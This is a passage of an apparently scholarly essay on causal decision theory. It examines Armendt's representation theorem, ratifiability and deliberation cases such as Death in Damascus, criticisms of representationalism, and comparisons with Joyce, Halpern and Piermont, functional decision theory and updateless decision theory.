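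The states in the dinner guest's problem fail for a more familiar reason, which is that his choice of wine can affect what his hosts cook. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they always cook chicken, a 0.1 chance that they always cook beef and a 0.6 chance that they match the dish to the wine. The probability of chicken is then 0.9 if he brings white and 0.3 if he brings red, as before. He is equally likely to bring either.

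Bringing white is worth 5 to him under the hypothesis that they serve beef. This is because they are probably serving beef because he brought red, in which case white would probably have got him chicken. If he also supposes that he brings white, the hosts must be people who always cook beef, and the value falls to −10. Chicken and beef therefore fail the test, but the general rule still gives white its correct value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The hosts' cooking habits pass the test, and Skyrms' rule gives 8 with those habits as the states.

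Other causal theorists have also looked for a rule that works with any partition. Sobel (1991), in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory*, which draws on work he published in 1989, proves two theorems of this kind. One analyses the utility of an option in terms of its conjunctions with circumstances, and it holds only for certain partitions. The other uses the option's utility conditional on each circumstance, and it holds for all of them:

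U(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) U(A given Sᵢ)

Sobel's unrestricted theorem has the same form as Armendt's general rule, and his restricted theorem corresponds to Skyrms' rule. He thought the restricted theorem was more useful for problems like Newcomb's, and the unrestricted one more important for theory.

Unlike Armendt, Sobel begins with a causal definition of expected utility, which weights each possible world by the probability that it would come about if the agent did A. According to Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, this definition counts both what is already the case and would remain so, and what the act would cause. Schwarz objects that a whole world, including its past, is hardly a consequence of a present act. If some worlds drop out for this reason, the weights add up to less than 1 and the result is too close to zero. If an agent cares only about doing A, and gives every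 world where he does it a value of 1, the expected utility of A could then be less than 1. Armendt avoids this problem because his weights are the probabilities of a partition, which always add up to 1, but he has to take the conditional preferences as given.

### Does the test replace causal judgement?

*Decision theory and partition dependence* suggests that independence from the partition may be only cosmetic, because every version of CDT needs causal information from somewhere. In Armendt's theory, that information comes from preferences such as the one that gives U(both, one) = 901,000. To reach that figure, the agent must suppose that he takes one box and then value taking both with the opaque box's contents unchanged. Someone who thought that taking both would have meant an empty opaque box might say 101,000 instead. If he valued taking one box in the same way, at 900,000 under either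 hypothesis, the general rule would recommend taking one box. The axioms do not obviously favour the first agent over the second.

The test therefore can't give an agent causal beliefs, but Armendt doesn't need it to, because he holds that the right partition depends on the beliefs the agent already has. An agent who is unsure how the boxes work can include that uncertainty in the states, using a method from Skyrms. In the smoking case, he might divide the possibilities first by whether the gene or smoking causes cancer, and then by the factors that matter under each hypothesis.

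This answers part of Eells's complaint that K-partitions demand too subtle a grasp of causation. The agent can test a proposed partition by asking himself how good an act looks under various suppositions, without needing a definition of causal independence. But he still needs firm preferences about acts he supposes he won't perform, and many people would probably consult their causal beliefs to form those preferences.

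Armendt compares the test with "screening off", a relation between probabilities that the philosopher Wesley Salmon used to distinguish causes from mere symptoms. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure, so the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. Similarly, supposing K screens off the effect that supposing A would otherwise have on the agent's preference for A. Armendt believes that this often happens because of the agent's causal beliefs, but he doesn't think it always must, so passing the test doesn't define being outside the agent's influence.

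In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, Hitchcock points out that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational decision both remove spurious correlations by conditioning on a carefully chosen partition. This similarity raises the question of which theory comes first. The name "causal decision theory" suggests that causation does, but Armendt's test doesn't settle the question.

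The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. A partition that fails them can still give the right value for an act by coincidence, for example if an overestimate in one state cancels an underestimate in another. Armendt therefore expects interesting necessary conditions to be hard to find.

### Choices that undermine themselves

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes ranks higher whatever the agent expects to do. Gibbard and Harper described a case where the ranking depends on the agent's expectations. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death's appointment book lists. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he will live if he is in the other city. The book was written weeks ago from reliable predictions of where he would be, so going to Aleppo is evidence that the book lists Aleppo. In 1986 Armendt used the story only to illustrate conditional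 preference. The man likes going to Aleppo less under the hypothesis that he goes there than under the hypothesis that he stays.

Suppose that surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0 and the book is right 90 percent of the time. If the man's probability of going to Aleppo is p, then

U(Aleppo) = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is 0.7, Aleppo is worth 0.34 and Damascus 0.66, so he should stay in Damascus. But as he becomes confident that he will stay, p falls below 0.5 and Aleppo becomes the better choice.

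Jeffrey had introduced ratifiable acts to deal with Newcomb's problem within his own theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. In Armendt's notation, A is ratifiable if U(A, A) is at least as great as U(B, A) for every alternative B. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, since 101,000 is more than 100,000, and taking one box isn't. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Harper lets him toss a coin, which is ratifiable if Death can't predict the toss, but the story is easily changed to rule this out by having Death hunt down anyone who randomises.

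As Schwarz recalls, a popular response in the early 1980s was to add a ratifiability requirement to CDT. Eells and Harper supported the case for some such addition with an example in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If q is the agent's probability that the forecast was C, then A, B and C are worth 1 + 4q, 3 − q and 2 + 2q respectively. CDT therefore recommends B when q is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when it is above 1/2. Only B is ratifiable. An agent who supposes he chooses A should expect the forecast "not C", which makes B better, and one who supposes he chooses C should expect the forecast "C", which makes A better. Eells and Harper concluded that B is the correct choice and that CDT goes wrong whenever it recommends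 something else. To fix this, Harper wanted to screen options for ratifiability, while Eells wanted the agent to take account of metatickles.

In 1988 Armendt denied that there was anything to remedy. If an agent starts with q at 0.6, A is worth 3.4, C 3.2 and B 2.4, and Armendt thinks the agent should clearly choose A. He accepts that the agent might learn something from watching his own deliberation and should use what he learns. But this is new information for CDT to work with, and Armendt sees no reason why it must always lead to B. The remaining argument for B is that a correct choice has to be ratifiable if a ratifiable one is available. Armendt rejects this because he thinks it is pleasant, but not essential, for the best act to be ratifiable, meaning that the agent would remain happy with it. He admits that the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions about the right answer.

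Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, develops the point about learning into a general account. At each moment, CDT endorses the act with the highest expected utility given the agent's current beliefs, and that act is rational if he acts then. If he keeps deliberating, his inclination to choose an act is new evidence that changes his beliefs, and CDT may then endorse a different act. Armendt calls this view "unadorned" causal decision theory because it adds no requirement of ratifiability or stability.

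Armendt uses it to answer Murder Lesion, Andy Egan's 2007 counterexample to CDT. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Since she doubts that she will shoot, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, so CDT endorses shooting. Egan finds this irrational because shooting would be a sign that she has the lesion. Armendt replies that once Mary expects to shoot, she should also expect to miss, and from then on CDT endorses not shooting. On his account, Egan has applied advice based on her earlier beliefs to her later ones. Armendt also distrusts the intuition that only refraining is rational, because it relies on stopping her deliberation after one step. If she went on to expect that she would refrain, CDT would endorse shooting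 again.

To describe where such deliberation leads, Armendt borrows a model from Skyrms in which the agent raises his probability of an act only if it looks better than his current overall expectation. In Damascus, the man can settle at p = 0.5, where the two cities are equally good and he has no reason to change his mind again. If the ride to Aleppo makes going there worth 0.08 less to him, this balance point moves to p = 0.45.

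Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce also think that deliberation should end at such an equilibrium, but their requirements are stronger than Armendt's. Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium when he decides. Joyce requires him to use all the information he can get without loss, including what he learns by deliberating, and this takes him to equilibrium if deliberating involves no loss. Armendt objects that it usually does involve some loss, so it can be rational to act sooner. As a practical shortcut that fits all three views, he suggests that an agent who sees his deliberation heading for a tie can just pick one of the tied options.

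Some philosophers want a more definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed degrees of ratifiability, which for two options means comparing U(A, A) − U(B, A) with U(B, B) − U(A, B). When the ride costs 0.08, this gives −0.88 for Aleppo and −0.72 for Damascus, so the man should stay. That seems sensible, since the ride has a cost and no benefit. Armendt, however, would let him pick either city at equilibrium.

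The three-act example is a harder case for Armendt's view. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 for C and 0.4 for A, and treats the predictor as practically infallible, so that q matches his probability of choosing C. If he adjusts his beliefs in small steps, he settles at a probability of 0.5 for each of A and C. Each is then worth 3 and B is worth 2.5, so he never moves towards B. This supports Armendt's claim that deliberation needn't lead to the ratifiable act. But if the predictor can also foresee which act the agent finally picks, the agent will get about 1 if he picks A and 4 if he picks C, for an average of 2.5, while agents who choose B get about 3.

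## Judging the result against critics and later theories

Armendt's theorem gives every act a causal expected utility, U(A), and an evidential value, U(A, A). In Newcomb's problem, U(A) is higher for taking both boxes, while U(A, A) is higher for taking one. Both values come from the same preferences, so it isn't obvious that the theorem supports CDT rather than EDT.

### Could an evidentialist accept the axioms?

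An evidentialist could accept all eleven axioms and still tell the agent to choose the act with the highest U(A, A). Armendt doesn't discuss this objection, and his proof doesn't answer it. The theorem describes how a coherent agent ranks things but doesn't determine which comparisons in the ranking should guide the agent's choice.

This position would be awkward, though, because the ranking includes the agent's unconditional preferences, and he prefers taking both boxes to taking one. The evidentialist would be telling him to choose the option he likes less, whereas Jeffrey meant the values in his theory to match an agent's preferences.

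An evidentialist would more naturally hold that a rational agent's unconditional preferences already follow news value, but such preferences can violate the axioms. In the swimmer example, swimming is worth 2 to him if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, and the cinema is worth 6 and 4. Suppose he tends to swim on dry days, so that his probability of rain is 0.1 given that he swims and 0.5 given that he goes to the cinema. Swimming then has a news value of 9.2 and the cinema 5, so a lottery with a 0.2 chance of swimming and a 0.8 chance of the cinema averages 5.84. But that lottery is worth 5.2 whether or not it rains, so axiom 8 requires it to be worth 5.2 overall.

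So the axioms do disfavor EDT. They require the weight on rain to be the same for every prospect, whereas in news values it can vary with the act. An evidentialist who wants to keep Jeffrey's account of preference has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### The axiom that two-boxers break

In 1988 Armendt asked the opposite question of where a two-boxer's preferences conflict with Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms for EDT. They must conflict somewhere, because any preferences that satisfy those axioms fit Jeffrey's rule, which ranks taking one box above taking both in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. Armendt traced the conflict to the Impartiality axiom.

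*Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation* (Konek 2024) illustrates Impartiality with four colours. Green and brown each pay £100, and blue and red pay nothing, so blue and red are equally bad news. We can test whether an agent thinks blue and red equally probable by asking whether he finds "blue or green" as good news as "red or green". If he thinks blue more probable than red, "blue or green" is worse news, because it is more likely to turn out blue than "red or green" is to turn out red. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result if we replace green with brown, or with any other proposition incompatible with blue and red.

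Armendt's counterexample adds a small windfall to Newcomb's problem. There is a slight chance that the agent will come across 1,000 dollars tomorrow, for reasons unconnected with the boxes, the forecast or his choice. Consider three propositions:

- X: the forecast was one box, he takes both, and there is no windfall.
- Y: the forecast was one box, he takes one, and there is a windfall.
- Z: the forecast was one box, he takes one, and there is no windfall.

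X and Y both leave the agent with $1,001,000, so he is indifferent between them. Let F be "the forecast was both boxes". Armendt sees no reason to doubt that the agent is also indifferent between "X or F" and "Y or F", and causal reasoning explains why. The agent can't influence the forecast, so he holds its probability fixed. If the forecast was one box, X and Y are equally good. If it was both, the two disjunctions are equivalent.

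Replacing F with Z changes the result. "X or Z" means that the forecast was one box and there is no windfall, so the agent could still gain an extra 1,000 by taking both boxes. "Y or Z" means that the forecast was one box and he takes one, so he gains an extra 1,000 only if there is a windfall. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the windfall has a 1 percent chance, then "X or Z" is worth 1,000,100 and "Y or Z" is worth 1,000,010. He therefore prefers "X or Z", which violates Impartiality.

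By contrast, an agent who ranks propositions as news values "X or F" at about 91,000 and "Y or F" at about 9,800, because X is eleven times as probable as Y on the same figures. Armendt accepts that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory correctly describes preferences for news, but he argues that preferences for action are different and are the ones that matter when an agent has to choose.

An evidentialist who counted the violation against two-boxers would be begging the question. Jeffrey's reason for the axiom was that a test of equal probability shouldn't depend on which third proposition is used. But the test works only if the agent weights a disjunction's parts by their probabilities given that the disjunction is true, and a causal theorist already rejects that weighting for states outside his influence. Defenders of Eells's version of EDT can reply instead that a rational agent who knows his own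 mind never has such preferences.

Armendt had hoped that locating the conflict would help him build a causal theory on Jeffrey and Bolker's foundation. He admitted that his own foundation lacked some of the virtues of theirs, such as not needing lotteries. Jeffrey's rule is correct within any one member of a K-partition, which gave reason to think a better foundation was possible, but in 1988 he couldn't yet produce one.

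### What a representation theorem can justify

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, make the more general criticism that all theorems of this type show only that an agent's preferences match those of some possible person who maximises expected utility. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk, but it isn't a clerk. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

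Uniqueness doesn't close the gap, because Armendt's theorem fixes the swimmer's probability of rain at 0.3 only among functions that obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which preserves the order of the numbers but breaks all the laws. The swimmer's 0.3 becomes about −0.57. With a suitably altered rule for combining beliefs and desires, the new numbers fit his preferences just as well.

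This matters for anyone who hopes to argue from the axioms to CDT. If rational preferences must obey the axioms, then a rational agent's preferences will look like those of someone who maximises expected utility. It doesn't follow that he ought to maximise expected utility as measured by his own beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. A puritan with coherent values would do the same, so Jones can be represented as a maximiser even though he has acted against everything he wants. A defender could claim only that people should behave *as if* they maximised expected utility, but that adds nothing to the demand that they obey the axioms, which the defender already assumed.

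Paul Weirich, in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts much of this but draws a more moderate conclusion. He describes a person who is confused about bets on a coin and bets as if heads had a probability of 60 percent, though past tosses have led him to believe it is 40 percent. If we define the person's probability by his bets, we get the wrong number, and "maximise expected utility" becomes only a requirement that preferences cohere with one another. Weirich suggests using the theorems to show that degrees of belief and desire are measurable when an agent's preferences are in good order. Maximising expected utility then needs a separate justification.

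That seems the right way to read Armendt. The argument for taking both boxes was always that the money is already in place, and people could see its force without the eleven axioms. CDT lacked an account of how its probabilities and utilities relate to preference, and a theory of measurement provides one.

Armendt's result relies on the agent's preferences coming from his beliefs and desires in the right way, much as a thermometer relies on mercury expanding with heat. This affects Armendt's test for K-partitions as well as his probabilities. Someone whose conditional preferences don't match his causal beliefs, like the man betting on the coin, could approve a partition that his own beliefs give him reason to reject.

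Real preferences can be inconsistent as well as incomplete. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people will drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. Armendt's idea of embedding a person's preferences in a fuller set deals well with gaps, but it can't repair preferences that already conflict, so for many people there may be nothing for the theorem to measure exactly.

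### Joyce's theorem

Joyce built his 1999 theorem by extending Bolker's, and so gave CDT roughly the foundation that Armendt had wanted in 1988, without lotteries. In Konek's summary, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(w || A) u(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, u(w) is the value of a world, and P(w || A) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. If supposing A means treating it as something he has learned, P(w || A) is an ordinary conditional probability and the formula is Jeffrey's. If it means asking what would happen were he to do A, the formula is causal. The agent then takes each world where he doesn't do A and moves its probability to nearby worlds where he does, with his causal beliefs determining which worlds count as nearby. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box is full, supposing that he takes one, is 0.9 on the evidential reading. On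 the causal reading it stays at 0.5.

Armendt attaches the hypothesis to preferences, so a single ranking contains both the causal and the evidential value of an act. Joyce instead attaches it to probabilities, and an act has one value once the kind of supposition is settled. Joyce's theorem is therefore more openly neutral, since an evidentialist can use all of it. But it doesn't determine which kind of supposition to use, and it assumes that the agent can already suppose things causally. Armendt at least offered a way to identify the relevant states from the agent's preferences.

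### Recovering a causal model from preferences

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), Halpern and Piermont go further and recover an agent's whole picture of what causes what. They use causal models of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, in which equations connect variables. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and the agent can intervene on the others.

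Their example is a simplified US Federal Reserve, in which every variable is either high (1) or low (0). A high interest rate makes inflation low. It also makes employment low, unless economic growth is high. The Fed's utility is twice the employment level minus the inflation level. If growth is high, a high rate yields 2 and a low rate yields 1. If growth is low, a high rate yields 0 and a low rate yields 1. The Fed should therefore choose the high rate when its probability of high growth is above 1/2.

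The theorem goes in the other direction, from preferences to causal beliefs. We can test whether the Fed believes that a high rate makes inflation low by looking at its preferences between two actions, one that sets the rate high and one that sets the rate high and also forces inflation to be low. If the Fed thinks the high rate would bring inflation down anyway, the extra intervention adds nothing and the Fed is indifferent. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences over such actions fit some causal model, probability function and utility function exactly when they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and another rules out circular influence.

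Armendt's test for K-partitions is similar, although Halpern and Piermont don't cite him. He also looks for an addition that makes no difference, but he adds a hypothesis, whereas they add an intervention. An advantage of their approach is that they consider conditional actions, such as "if growth is high, set a high rate; otherwise set a low one", rather than asking how good swimming is "supposing it rains". An agent could choose such an action, so ranking it raises none of Bradley's worries about comparing preferences across hypotheses. However, their agent still needs preferences about interventions that nobody can perform, such as setting inflation directly.

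If the agent doesn't care whether a variable takes the value 1 or 2, we can't tell from his preferences which value he expects an intervention to produce. The causal model is therefore unique only if such ties never arise. The theorem covers single decisions, not sequences. It also assumes that the agent is certain of the equations, although he can often represent doubt about an equation by adding a variable that switches it on or off.

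None of this helps settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Halpern and Piermont treat acts as interventions from the outset, and in Pearl's models an intervention on an act does not change the act's causes or their other effects. An agent who thinks of his choice that way already accepts causal decision theory.

### Functional decision theory in Armendt's framework

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has in effect already computed the same function, just as two distant calculators can do the same sum. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, he therefore imagines that the predictor foresaw it, and so he takes only one. He also smokes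 in the smoking-gene case, because the gene doesn't compute his decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares borrow Joyce's theorem as a foundation. They quote his view that the causal and evidential theories agree about how to value prospects but differ over which perspective to assess an act from. They offer FDT as a third perspective. They also cite Skyrms, but not Armendt, and there is no sign that his theorem influenced them.

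The borrowing has a weakness, because Joyce's formula spreads probability over worlds where the supposition is true, and some of FDT's suppositions are true in no world. If the agent's function in fact outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. For now, FDT takes as given which things depend on the function's output, and they call working this out from evidence perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

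Armendt's framework can nevertheless describe the functional agent's preferences in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is 90 percent accurate whatever the agent decides, and that the agent starts out equally likely to take one box or both. The table gives the value of taking both boxes under four hypotheses, a calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares don't do.

| Hypothesis | Causal agent | Functional agent |
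|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full | 1,001,000 | 101,000 |
| The opaque box is full and he takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| The prediction is right | 501,000 | 1,000 |
| The prediction is right and he takes both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the box is full, the functional agent has probably taken one box and the predictor has probably foreseen it. His figure is 101,000 because, if he had decided to take both, the predictor would probably have foreseen that instead and left the box empty.

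Armendt's condition for a K-partition is that adding the act to the hypothesis must not change the act's value. For the causal agent, the contents of the box meet this condition, but the accuracy of the prediction does not. For the functional agent, only the accuracy of the prediction meets it. His states are therefore "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and under Skyrms' rule he should take one box.

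These figures are consistent with Armendt's axioms, so his theorem alone doesn't imply that an agent should take both boxes. It does imply this for an agent who holds the prediction fixed when he supposes a different choice. The argument that he *should* suppose this way has to come from outside the theorem, and causal theorists and one-boxers have disputed it since 1969.

### A doubt about axiom 6

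Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, also changes what the agent evaluates. The agent chooses a policy, a plan for responding to each possible observation, and judges it as he would before observing anything. Suppose a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she foresees that he will pay her 1,000 dollars in town. A man who follows CDT would not pay once he was in town, so she leaves him behind, but she would rescue a man whose policy is to pay.

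Dai came to this theory partly because he doubted the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds. The usual defence is that only one prize is awarded, so C shouldn't affect how the agent compares A with B. Axiom 6 is a version of the same idea for indifference and fifty-fifty lotteries.

In Dai's example, an agent is copied in his sleep. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, and neither knows which he is. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives him vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of them to receive a working vaccine. Suppose only one vaccine works and he has no idea which. Since the original and the copy will reason alike and press the same button, he should press C.

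If he treats his uncertainty about who he is as a lottery, this choice violates axiom 6. He is indifferent between receiving vaccine A and vaccine B, so the axiom requires him to be indifferent between vaccine A for certain and an even chance of either. But button C, which gives him that even chance, is clearly better than button A. The usual defence fails because both "prizes" are awarded, one in each room.

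Armendt has a good answer to this case. His mixtures are draws by a genie who awards a single prize. If the genie tosses one coin to decide which vaccine both people get, there is still only an even chance that anyone is protected, and indifference is reasonable. The agent can also describe the outcomes more fully, as "both get A" or "one gets each". This removes the violation, but the probability that he is the original then has no use. The example therefore limits the hypotheses to which Armendt's theorem applies, but does not affect his ordinary cases of rain, restaurants and boxes.

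A wider doubt about independence is harder to answer. If a predictor's behaviour in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, the value of the agent's choice in one branch of a lottery can depend on his plans for a branch that never happens. Some defenders of updateless theories reply that independence still holds if the agent applies it to whole policies instead of single acts. Dai's own theory kept expected utility, but only as a placeholder for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics.

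Whether a rational agent must satisfy the independence axiom was still an open question in 2026. An agent who violates it and reconsiders at every step may pay to swap one plan for another and then pay again to swap back. He can avoid this by sticking to his original plan, but then he will sometimes act against what he prefers at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable. The proof of Armendt's theorem needs the axiom, because the first step uses it to assign numbers to the agent's preferences.
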